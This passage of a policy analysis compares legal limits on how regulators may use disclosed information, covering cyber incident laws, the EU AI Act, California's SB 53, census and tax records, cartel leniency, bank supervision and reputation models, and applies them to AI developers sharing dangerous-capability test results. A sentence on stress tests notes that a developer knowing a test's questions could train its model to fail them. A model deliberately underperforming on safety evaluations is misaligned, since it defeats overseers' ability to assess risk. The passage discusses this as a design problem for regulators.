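The law goes further than the other two in keeping reports out of court. Nobody may demand a report in a lawsuit or use it as evidence, and the same protection covers drafts and other records that a company created only to prepare the report. Records made for any other reason stay available, including an engineer's notes on what went wrong if the engineer wrote them to fix the system. The same rule would leave most of an AI developer's evaluation logs unprotected, because developers produce them as a routine part of building a model.

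If a company refuses to report an incident, CISA can subpoena the information, and if the answers suggest a violation, it may pass them to a regulator or prosecutor who can act on them. Companies that report are treated better, which gives companies a reason to report that does not depend on trust, as long as CISA is likely to find out about incidents they hide.

| | Cyber threats (2015) | Infrastructure (2002) | Incident reports (2022) |
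|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | All levels of government | All levels of government; private parties in civil lawsuits | All levels of government |
| Main barred use | Regulating lawful activities | Use outside the law's purposes; direct use in civil lawsuits | Regulation based solely on the report |
| Derivative use | Unclear; duplicate information is usable | Largely open | Largely open |
| Access for outsiders | Exempt from public records laws | Exempt from public records laws | Exempt from public records laws; barred as evidence |
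| Penalty for misuse | Left to agency procedures | None stated; prison for leaks | None stated in the use provisions |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 unless renewed | None | None |

### What the AI laws restrict

The main AI laws protect developers from publicity much better than they protect them from regulators.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It gives particular protection to trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

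The deletion rule is the closest the Act comes to limiting use. It could stop officials from keeping an old test result indefinitely in case it became useful. But the AI Office collects information partly to assess compliance, so the rule does not stop the Office from basing a fine on what a developer sent.

EU competition law shows that the AI Act's omission of a purpose limit was a choice. Article 28 of the 2003 regulation on antitrust enforcement lets the Commission use information from its investigations only for the purpose for which it was acquired. A similar rule in the AI Act would not help a developer much if the stated purpose were enforcing the Act, but it would make the information harder to reuse under a different law.

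A developer can seek damages if the Commission breaks its duty of confidentiality. Stanley Adams, an employee of the drugmaker Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission evidence of the company's anticompetitive conduct. The Commission then gave Roche copies of documents from which the company could identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. Years later, in 1985, the EU's highest court ordered the Commission to compensate him for only half of his losses because it thought he was partly to blame.

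The EU's code of practice adds reporting duties but no limits on how the reported information is used. Kodama and Chen note that signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. They also quote Commission guidelines saying that developers that do not sign may receive more requests for information. Refusing to sign is therefore a poor way to keep information from the AI Office.

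People harmed by a product may be able to get the same records through the courts. The EU's revised product liability directive lets a court order a company to hand over relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Article 78 binds the officials who hold a developer's report but does not protect the developer's own copy of the underlying tests.

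California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to reports on developers' internal use of their models to staff who need to know. But it may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. It must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security, but it may still share the reports despite those risks. The state attorney general, who alone can seek fines under the law, may use the reports like any other evidence.

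This seems deliberate. In a report for the governor that preceded the law, Bommasani and colleagues expected existing regulators to act on the risks that incident reports revealed. Employees can also take evidence of a violation straight to the attorney general, who enforces the law, so limiting the use of company reports would not have kept the facts from that office.

According to Kodama and Chen, New York's RAISE Act is much like SB 53, except that it sets a shorter deadline and requires more detailed safety frameworks. As amended, it places a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator of banks and insurers. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it does not bar the state from using a developer's reports to impose these fines.

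| Law | Does it limit publication? | Does it limit use by regulators? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Yes | Barely: it limits what officials may request and how long they may keep it |
| EU code of practice | Relies on Article 78 | No |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Broadly follows California | No |

One reason for the gap may be that, as Pustozerova and colleagues write, the precise goal of AI incident reporting remains undefined. The goal might be to reproduce a failure, identify attackers, or support audits and liability decisions. A law cannot limit the use of information to its purpose until lawmakers choose among these goals, and including liability would leave developers with little protection.

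The ten-year renewal of the 2015 cyber threat law under consideration in Congress would preserve a limit on use, but it would cover AI developers only in part. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law does not mention AI. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but that Congress should still update them to include distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. That update would protect a developer that reports an attack on its model. Protecting a developer that reports that its own model is dangerous would require a broader definition, and lawmakers would have to decide whether they wanted to stop regulators from acting on such a report.

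### The census in wartime

A legislature can later remove the limits it sets on how disclosed information is used. When Americans answered the 1940 census, the law restricted the use of their answers to statistics and set penalties for census staff who revealed them. In March 1942, three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Department give census information to other agencies for use in the war.

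The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found records showing that officials used this power against individuals. In August 1943 the Treasury Department asked the Census Bureau for information on people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and within about a week the Bureau supplied the names, addresses and other details of 79 people. The Bureau broke no rule, because Congress had already changed the law. The 79 people had given their answers under the old law, but the new one had no savings clause to protect those answers.

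The Census Bureau did more damage without any change to the law. In early 1942 it gave the army tables showing how many Japanese Americans lived in each city block on the West Coast, and the army used them to plan the removal of about 110,000 people to camps. The tables counted as statistics because they named nobody. Keeping individual answers confidential did little to protect a group that lived close together. Anonymous figures on dangerous AI models would do as little to protect the few companies that build them.

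The wartime power expired in 1947, and the restrictions returned. It is hard to say whether the episode made people less willing to answer later censuses. The transfer of names was largely unknown until Anderson and Seltzer published their findings in 2007, so it cannot have had much effect before then, and answering the census is compulsory. Studies of later censuses suggest that worry about confidentiality reduces response a little. Eleanor Singer and colleagues found that people with this concern were somewhat less likely to return their forms in 1990.

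The case suggests that legal limits on use are especially vulnerable in emergencies. Congress still valued the census when it lifted the protection, but the information had suddenly become valuable for something else, as in the situation Kydland and Prescott's theory describes.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

US tax law protects disclosed information more strongly than any of the cyber laws do. Congress rewrote its confidentiality rules in 1976, after officials in the Nixon administration sought tax information about political opponents. Section 6103 of the tax code bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from disclosing returns except in listed circumstances. A federal employee who wilfully breaks the rule commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and taxpayers can sue the government for at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure.

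Many immigrants without legal status have filed tax returns, partly because they understood that the IRS would not share their information with immigration officials. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on a process for sharing this information, relying on an exception that lets other agencies obtain some tax information for criminal investigations. Immigration and Customs Enforcement then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000.

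Judges disagreed about whether this was legal. In May 2025, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the agreement, ruling that it fell within the exception as written. In November, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who could examine what the agencies had done, halted the sharing and found that the IRS had probably broken the law. The statute requires an agency to supply the taxpayer's address with its request, but many requests lacked a usable one because immigration officials were trying to find out where the taxpayers lived.

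By then they had the addresses, and although a court can order an agency to stop using information, the order is hard to enforce once staff have copied it into their own files. The threat of prison did not prevent the transfer either. Officials had a legal argument for what they did, and prosecutors would struggle to show that somebody following a signed agreement had wilfully broken the law. The prosecutors also work for the same administration. In the game, the expected penalty can therefore be close to zero, even when the statutory penalty is severe, if the law contains an exception that officials can plausibly stretch.

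Yale University's Budget Lab projected in 2025 that the sharing would reduce tax revenue by about $313 billion over ten years, because immigrants would stop filing or move into undeclared work. This forecast depends on assumptions about how frightened people would be, and the Budget Lab gave a wide range around it.

### Cartel confessions

Competition authorities in Europe offer leniency to companies that confess to fixing prices. The first company to confess can avoid the fine entirely. But its confession would help customers seeking compensation for the inflated prices, and the authority's promise does not bind those customers.

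In 2008 Germany's competition authority fined several makers of decorative paper a total of €62 million. Pfleiderer, a company that had bought more than €60 million of paper from them, asked the authority for its whole file, including the confessions, to prepare a claim for damages. A German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether EU law allowed this. In June 2011 the Court of Justice replied that EU law did not forbid it, and that national judges had to decide case by case, weighing the claimant's right to compensation against the need to protect leniency programmes.

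In 2012 the German court refused to give Pfleiderer the confessions, but companies deciding whether to confess now had to guess how a future judge would balance the two interests. An AI regulator could keep its word, as the German authority did, and still be unable to assure a developer that a court would never give its report to the victims of an accident. In the United States, bank regulators have a legal privilege that helps them resist demands for disclosure, but AI regulators have no established equivalent.

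EU lawmakers responded in 2014 with a directive on damages that bars national courts from ever ordering a party or an authority to disclose a leniency statement. The ban has no exception for strong claims, which removes the uncertainty that the 2011 ruling had created. Emails and meeting notes that existed before the investigation remain available, so a company cannot hide old evidence by attaching it to a confession. The directive also limits how much a company with full immunity must pay to other cartel members' customers.

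The same directive made it easier to sue cartels. A final decision by a national competition authority now proves the violation in that country's courts, and a confession often leads to such a decision. Private claimants can therefore benefit from the confession without seeing it, a derivative use that the directive deliberately allows.

OECD figures show that leniency applications fell sharply after 2015 in many parts of the world. Lawyers often blame the growing cost of damages claims, which would fit the idea that companies care more about the consequences of disclosure than about who reads the document. Applications also fell in countries outside the EU, where the directive does not apply, and the fall could partly reflect fewer cartels or better-hidden ones. Still, applications fell in Europe even though the confessions themselves had better legal protection than ever.

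## Confidential bank supervision

Banks tell their supervisors far more than cartel members confess, even without a promise of leniency. Examiners read a bank's loan files, forecasts and board papers, and can order changes or seek fines based on what they find. In return, the law keeps almost all of this material from the public. The record of bank supervision therefore gives some idea of how candid developers might be with an AI regulator that offered them only secrecy.

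### How an examination works

Examiners visit most US banks at least once a year, or every 18 months if the bank is small and in good condition. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) describes how examiners rate a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They combine these into an overall rating called CAMELS, after the initials. Between visits, supervisors analyse the data that banks file. At large banks, they keep offices in the headquarters all year.

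Much of an examiner's work is checking the bank's own judgement. If a bank classifies a loan to a property company as sound but an examiner finds missed payments in the file, the examiner can reclassify the loan, and the bank then has to recognise a likely loss. After the examination, the examiners send the board a report listing the faults the bank must correct. A poor examination rating also makes deposit insurance more expensive and can delay a merger.

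### Who controls the findings

These reports and ratings, and the correspondence around them, are called confidential supervisory information. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a formal definition in August 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the definition includes investigatory files, internal agency memos and testimony about supervision. So the term covers what officials write about a bank as well as what the bank tells them.

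US rules treat confidential supervisory material as the regulator's property, even when the copy is in the bank's own files. The Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?* notes that only a bank's top management learns its CAMELS rating. The bank may not publish the rating without permission. An Open Banker opinion piece complains that banks could not use examination material to defend themselves against charges of breaking the rules. It adds that the Treasury secretary cannot see the material without a waiver or a special arrangement.

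The Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports from public requests. In lawsuits, regulators can also invoke the bank examination privilege, which judges developed to keep communication between banks and examiners frank. In 1992, a federal appeals court in Washington explained that supervision is a continual exchange of comments and responses and depends on the quality of that exchange. The privilege protects opinions and recommendations but not plain facts, and a judge can override it for good cause. A separate statute lets a bank show its regulator a lawyer's confidential advice without losing the right to withhold that advice from everyone else.

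These protections are incomplete. *Transparency and Confidentiality* (2014) argues that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, left it far too uncertain whether the data that regulators gather will stay confidential.

Supervisors keep their findings from the public but openly use them to order changes, set insurance premiums and punish violations, so none of this is a promise of limited use.

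| Question | Bank supervision | Limited-use promise |
|---|---|---|
| May the public read the findings? | Rarely | Only if the terms allow it |
| May officials use them to order changes or impose fines? | Yes | Only if that is a stated purpose |
| May the company refuse to provide information? | No | Often, where disclosure is voluntary |
| May the company publish the findings itself? | Only with permission | Usually |

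Bank supervision includes restrictions on how information is used, but they bind parties other than the regulator. In June 2026 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, proposed letting banks share supervisory information with technology suppliers, possible merger partners and others without asking the agency first. Most outside recipients would have to sign an agreement not to use the information for any other purpose, and the FDIC could sue anyone who broke it, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

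### Why banks cooperate

In the game described earlier, a developer stops sharing if it is certain the regulator will make wider use of a bad result. Banks are in roughly that position every year, so they must have some reason to cooperate other than trusting officials to limit their use of the information.

Banks disclose information to examiners mainly because they have no choice. Examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and a bank that persistently refuses can lose its deposit insurance, without which it could hardly operate. Anyone who falsifies a bank's books to deceive an examiner risks up to 30 years in prison. Examiners also return, so if they catch a manager in a lie this year, they will check everything that manager says next year, which takes up the bank's time and money even if nobody is prosecuted.

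Banks can still evade examiners who have the right to see everything, because the examiners have to know what to ask for. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, although the OCC kept dozens of examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left data about the portfolio out of its routine reports and answered questions with general assurances.

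Banks also hold back when they doubt that their information is safe. In April 2025, after the OCC disclosed that hackers had been reading its officials' emails, JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly sent it less information electronically. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the bank regulators said they would restrict the sending and storage of highly sensitive information, partly by reviewing it at the bank instead. They also promised to tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromised the banks' data. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) points out that a binding rule makes banks report serious breaches within 36 hours, while the regulators made their own promise in a memo that nobody can enforce.

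### Edward Simpson Prescott's case for secrecy

The standard argument for keeping bank supervisors' information secret is that publishing it makes it harder to collect. Edward Simpson Prescott, an economist at the Richmond Fed, made this argument in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). It explains why supervisors might need secrecy even though they can compel disclosure, investors would find the information useful, and taxpayers have already paid for it.

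Suppose a weak bank has a hidden loss. If it admits the loss, its supervisor will make demands that cost it 10. If it hides the loss and examiners discover it, the bank loses 100. It will therefore admit the loss if the chance of discovery is above 0.1. Now suppose the supervisor publishes what it learns, and frightened depositors cost the bank another 20. The bank will now admit the loss only if the chance of discovery is above 0.3, so the supervisor has to check far more thoroughly to get the same admission. Publication costs a healthy bank nothing, so the information the supervisor loses is about weak banks, which it most needs to understand.

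Prescott also explains why the law bars banks, as well as supervisors, from disclosing ratings. If banks could publish their own, the unravelling described earlier would follow and confidentiality would be pointless.

One reply is to publish the information and punish dishonesty more severely. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024) takes this view and objects that Prescott leaves out the benefits of publication for market discipline and financial stability. In the example, a penalty of 300 would make the bank honest again at the old chance of discovery. But a bank close to insolvency, which has the most to hide, could not pay it. The threat of prison would still deter its managers, though prosecutors would have to prove intent to deceive.

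Secrecy about the report may not be enough either, because depositors can often see what the regulator does next. *Disclosure of stress test results* models a regulator whose examinations are secret but whose interventions are visible. To get banks to tell the truth, this regulator has to leave some weak banks alone. Lenders know this and charge banks more for uninsured debt. This is as close as the theory of bank supervision comes to a limited-use promise, and it implies that a regulator whose actions are visible has to combine secrecy with restraint. The same would apply to an AI regulator, since a delayed launch would be just as visible as an order to a bank.

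Prescott's worry has some historical support. In early 1932 a new federal body, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, began lending to distressed banks, and bank failures slowed. President Herbert Hoover later said he had been assured that the borrowers' names would stay confidential. A law passed that July required the corporation to report the names, and Congress soon released them. According to Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, banks became less willing to borrow for fear of looking weak, and an even bigger wave of failures followed. The banking system had many other problems in 1932, so publication cannot explain the whole wave. The episode also concerns banks that avoided asking for help rather than banks that hid facts from examiners.

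### What changed when enforcement orders became public

Until 1989, US regulators generally kept even their formal orders against banks secret. In 1985, the FDIC proposed publishing them, but banks warned that this could cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the idea. Congress required publication four years later, after a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages.

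*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares regulators' behaviour before and after the change, which required finding orders that had been secret. An early draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019), explains that when regulators ended an old order after 1989, they had to publish a notice naming the bank and giving the order's original date. These notices don't reveal orders that regulators both issued and ended before the law changed. Later versions of the study add some orders from 1983 and 1984 found in the National Archives.

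After 1989, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on signs of trouble that outsiders could see, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*. Before then, a bank with a high share of bad loans (at the 75th percentile) was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with a low share (at the 25th). Afterwards, it was 1.75 times as likely. The orders also became 46% longer, and they were harder to read and contained more boilerplate. In counties with more newspapers per person, regulators became 40% more likely to issue an order and intervened 31% faster, which suggests that they were worried about their reputations.

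After regulators began publishing enforcement orders, depositors withdrew money, and banks under an order failed 74% faster than before, or almost nine months earlier, even though their capital had improved slightly. The savings and loan crisis was also changing banking then, but Kleymenova and Tomy (2021), in a working-paper version, *Observing Enforcement*, report that their results held up when they tested for that and other possible explanations.

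The study does not measure whether banks became less candid with examiners. Regulators may have shifted towards public signals because banks told them less in private, which would fit Prescott's argument, or because they expected criticism and wanted evidence they could defend in public. The newspaper result favours the second explanation.

Bank regulators acted more often and sooner once the public could see what they did. Secrecy had apparently made it easier for them to hold back, whether for good reasons or just to put off a difficult decision. An AI regulator that published its decisions would probably find it harder to keep a promise to limit its use of what developers disclose.

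### Stress tests and secret models

In a stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. It publishes many of the results, and first did so in 2009, during the financial crisis, for the 19 largest banks. Prescott and Slivinski thought that routine examinations should stay secret but that publishing the stress test results made sense, because the test was meant to reassure investors and could not do so unless they saw the results.

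Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, favour publishing the results but describe several risks. Publication lets investors discipline weak banks and lets outsiders judge the supervisors. But it can also lead banks to make bad decisions, such as sacrificing sound lending to pass the test. Investors may overreact to bad news because each expects the others to sell. Traders may also do less research of their own, which leaves supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

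Disclosure can also destroy insurance arrangements between banks, as *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) shows. Banks that do not know which of them will run short of money can agree to cover one another's losses, but nobody will insure a bank once a test reveals that it is in trouble. The paper also shows that some disclosure may be necessary when banks look so weak that nobody would otherwise deal with them. Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests* similarly advises regulators to withhold details about individual banks in good times and release them in a crisis.

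In June 2020, the Fed planned instead to withhold individual banks' results from its Covid-19 pandemic analysis. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti, in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, warned that this would damage the whole exercise's credibility. Under pressure, a regulator can evidently change a policy on openness as easily as a policy of restraint.

Economists disagree more about whether to publish the models that produce the results. Goldstein and Sapra want them kept secret so that banks do not "study to the test", as Chicago Booth's *Bank Stress Tests* puts it. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, agree that banks game a model they can see, but point out that a bank that does not know how the test treats a certain kind of loan may avoid making one that would benefit society, for fear of failing. The regulator can solve this by making the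 test easier, though revealing part of the model is sometimes better. Zhao (2023), in *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*, adds that banks with bad assets may manipulate what they report once they know how the regulator will assess it.

The Fed has become more open about its stress-test models, though not entirely by choice. It described them only broadly until 2018 and in somewhat more detail from 2019, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024. In October 2025 it opened the models to public comment, as the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025) had recommended. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in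 Stress Testing Framework*.

The Fed approved its final stress test rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. It will ask for comment on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Bao reports in the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the only dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests and so make banks less resilient.

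AI regulators face the same choice. A developer that knows the questions in a test for dangerous abilities can train its model to fail them. But the NSA's test for covered models is secret, and a developer that cannot predict the result of a secret test may hold back a model that would have helped defenders, just as a bank may turn down a useful loan.

### Promising to be tough

Bank supervisors' best-known promise is to close banks that take reckless risks, but they often spare those banks. Mailath and Mester's *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (1994) models this with a regulator that cannot commit in advance to closing a bank and decides only after seeing what the bank has done.

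Suppose closing a risky bank today would cost the deposit insurer 10. If the regulator leaves it open, there is a 0.6 chance that the bank recovers at no cost and a 0.4 chance that it fails later at a cost of 20. Waiting costs 8 on average, which is less than 10, so the regulator waits. If the bank had been sure that the regulator would close it, it would have made safer loans and cost the insurer nothing. Banks can predict that the regulator will wait, so they ignore the threat of closure and make risky loans.

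This is also time inconsistency, but a bank supervisor is tempted to do less than it threatened, while an AI regulator is tempted to use a bad result in ways it promised not to. They differ because closing a bank immediately hurts depositors, borrowers and perhaps other banks, whereas delaying an AI model that hardly anyone uses yet mostly hurts its developer. Once millions of customers depend on a model, its regulator may, like a bank supervisor, look for reasons to leave it alone.

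Forbearance made the savings and loan crisis far more expensive, and taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to act when a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, falls below set levels. A bank whose capital falls below the required minimum must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of assets, the regulator must put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days or document why another course would be better.

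The rule works as a commitment device, but its effectiveness depends on how well its trigger, a bank's reported capital, reflects the bank's condition. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the process because it lacked capital and then failed during the financial crisis had caused a loss to the insurance fund. Capital is a late signal because a bank can delay admitting that its loans have gone bad. Examiners may see the trouble much earlier, but the rule does not require them to act on it.

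How tough examiners are depends partly on whom they work for. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used a rule that makes state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, neither side can pick the easier banks. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this with upgrades. More lenient states had more bank failures. The study found no sign that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at the banks. Their leniency seemed to come from giving more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources.

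The banks themselves also reported lower-quality assets under federal examiners than under state examiners. What a company admits therefore seems to depend on how closely it expects the examiner to look, even when its legal duty to be honest is the same.

Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020) studied political pressure on bank regulators in *Does Regulatory and Supervisory Independence Affect Financial Stability?* They built an index of regulators' independence in 43 countries from 1999 to 2019 and found that banks had fewer bad loans after reforms that increased independence, with no apparent loss of profit or efficiency. Governments often reform several things at once, so independence may not explain all of the improvement. If it did help, the likely reason is that independent supervisors find it easier to be tough. This would help a bank supervisor keep a promise to be tough, but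 an AI regulator needs help keeping a promise to limit how it uses the information developers disclose.

US bank regulators have recently been limiting how strictly they supervise. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). By October, about two months later, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee was asking regulators to scrap recent limits on supervisory criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

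### The Silicon Valley Bank records

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion. Seven weeks later the Fed published a review by Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, along with more than two dozen confidential documents from the bank's file. The documents included examination reports and letters that the bank itself could not lawfully have released.

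The documents embarrassed the Fed as much as the bank. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2021 examiners told the bank that its planning for a loss of deposits had basic weaknesses, but they still rated its liquidity satisfactory. Supervisors were still preparing an agreement to make the bank correct its faults when the run began. Prompt corrective action did not help, because the bank's official capital ratios, which left out most of its losses on bonds, stayed well above the minimum.

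CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that outsiders might have raised the alarm if they had known more about the bank earlier. That is possible, but the bank's published accounts already showed the losses on its bonds, and most depositors took no notice until March. Publishing the examiners' criticisms might have caught their attention, or might only have started the run sooner.

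The Fed's rules let it release supervisory information when it chooses, and the privilege belongs to the regulator rather than the bank, so publishing the file did not break a promise to the bank. The 1991 law also requires an inspector general to review any failure that causes a large loss to the insurance fund, and these reviews are normally public. Banks could therefore have known that secrecy might end if they failed. Disclosure at that point may worry managers more than shareholders, who have usually lost their money by then. In January 2025 the FDIC sued 17 of the bank's former executives and directors.

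No study has shown whether other banks became less open with examiners after the release. Those banks might have seen the case as exceptional, or decided they could do little about it as long as examiners could still demand the same files.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

Confidentiality would help AI developers less than it helps banks. A bank can fail within days if depositors learn that it is weak, whereas a developer has more to fear from the regulator than from publicity. In the simple game, the developer loses 100 from wider use. If 30 of that came from publicity, keeping the result secret would cut the loss to 70, and the developer would share if it thought the chance of wider use was below about 0.57, up from 0.4. If only 10 came from publicity, the limit would rise only to about 0.44.

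Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. Prescott's argument implies that a testing centre would have to stop developers from announcing good results, because otherwise people would infer bad results from a developer's silence. Developers already describe government tests in the safety reports they publish with new models. Banning such announcements would leave customers and researchers knowing even less about those tests.

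Compulsory access would reveal less to an AI regulator than to a bank examiner, because a developer may have no record of a dangerous ability it never tested for, while a bank's loans are on file before the examiner arrives. Bank regulators now propose to review some of the most sensitive material at the bank's offices. Doing the same with AI developers' most sensitive material would at least reduce the risk of theft.

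The rotation of state and federal examiners may be the most useful practice for AI regulators to copy. If two bodies took turns testing each developer's models on a fixed schedule, a persistent difference between their findings would show that one was more lenient or less skilled. The comparison might also show whether developers admitted more to the stricter body. Because there are only a few large developers, it would take years to become reliable, though less time if both bodies sometimes tested the same model.

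AI regulators could also publish old files on a schedule instead of waiting for a disaster. The FDIC has proposed lifting most restrictions on confidential information after 25 years. AI models go out of date much sooner than that, so a regulator might release its files after two or three years, removing any details that would still help an attacker. Developers would know from the start when their files would become public, and outsiders could check how officials had used the results.

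## Reputation as a substitute for legal restraint

A regulator may keep a promise about how it will use test results even if no court would enforce it. The regulator will want more results next year, and developers who learn of a breach may not supply them. This would give it a reason to keep its promise if outsiders could check how officials had used earlier results. Economists have studied this possibility most closely in central banks.

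### Temptation and enforcement

In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), a central bank can gain today by creating more inflation than people expect, but it expects to lose later because people stop believing it. Barro and Gordon call the gain the temptation and the loss the enforcement. The bank keeps its promise if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation.

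People in the model believe the bank's announcement for this year if last year's inflation matched their expectations. If the bank surprised them, they expect high inflation for one year and then trust it again. In the earlier example, a bank that had promised zero inflation could gain 8 by breaking its promise, and society would then lose 8 the next year. But the bank gives a later loss less weight than a present gain. If it values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, the loss counts for only 7.2 against the gain of 8, so the bank breaks its promise.

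A more modest promise can succeed, because a bank that has announced some inflation gains less from a surprise. In the version of the model used earlier, Barro and Gordon's result for the lowest inflation rate that people will believe is:

lowest credible inflation = b × (1 − δ) ÷ (1 + δ)

Here b is the benefit of each point of surprise inflation, and δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. With b at 4, a bank with a discount factor of 0.9 can credibly promise inflation as low as about 0.2 points, while one with a discount factor of 0.5 can promise no less than 1.3. Similarly, an AI regulator might be able to keep a promise with exceptions for the most serious results, even if it could not keep an absolute one.

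### How patient the regulator must be

In the simple game described earlier, a regulator with a bad result gains 10 by breaking its promise, and each later model that the developer shares is worth an expected 6 to it. If the developer stopped sharing for only one model, as people do in Barro and Gordon's example, the regulator would lose at most 6 and would always break the promise. Suppose instead that the developer never shares again. The regulator's loss, as it sees it on the day of the breach, is:

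6δ + 6δ² + 6δ³ + … = 6δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Later disclosures are worth at least 10 to the regulator if its discount factor is 0.625 or more. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 54, far more than the 10 it would gain by breaking its promise. The developer would not have to withdraw for good to deter this regulator, which would lose 10.26 if it missed disclosures about the next two models.

Now suppose that a new official takes over before each model, with only a 0.6 chance of honouring the arrangement. If a successor breaks it, developers find out and stop sharing. The present official then has less to lose by breaking the promise, because the disclosures may stop anyway. The discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), later disclosures are worth only about 7, and the official breaks the promise. For the official to keep it, each successor would need at least about a 0.7 chance of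 honouring the arrangement.

A more alarming result can also lead the regulator to break its promise. If breaking it gains the regulator 100 instead of 10, the regulator needs a discount factor of about 0.94 to keep it, so even the official with a discount factor of 0.9 and no fear of being replaced breaks it.

These figures assume that the wronged developer always discovers a breach and is the only one to react. The table changes both assumptions for a case with five developers, each sharing one model per period.

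| Who stops sharing after a breach | Discount factor needed if the gain is 10 | Discount factor needed if the gain is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The wronged developer | 0.625 | 0.943 |
| All five developers | 0.250 | 0.769 |
| The wronged developer, if it discovers one breach in twenty | 0.971 | 0.997 |
| All five, if they discover one breach in twenty | 0.870 | 0.985 |

Reputation therefore restrains a regulator best when developers can see when it breaks its promises, deal with it often, expect its officials to stay in their posts, and respond to how it treats other developers.

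### How well AI meets these conditions

Developers would seldom see a regulator break its promise. Barro and Gordon consider a similar difficulty for central banks, which only partly control inflation. They suggest that people would stop trusting a bank whenever inflation passed some critical level, which would sometimes punish a bank that had done nothing wrong. A developer that loses a government contract would likewise struggle to tell whether the regulator had misused its information or it had just been unlucky. If it treats every such loss as a breach, it will stop sharing with honest regulators too, but if it never does, a dishonest regulator can misuse information without losing access to it.

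Developers and regulators deal with each other often enough for a regulator to build a reputation. Anthropic, for example, had shared Claude Mythos Preview with the US government by April 2026 and Mythos 5 by June. But developers learn how far they can trust a regulator only when a result is bad, and they learn most when it is very bad. Suppose five developers each share two models a year, one model in five has a bad result, and one bad result in ten is alarming. Over five years, the regulator would see about ten bad results, one of them alarming. It might keep its promise over the nine ordinary ones, and developers would still not know how it would treat the alarming one.

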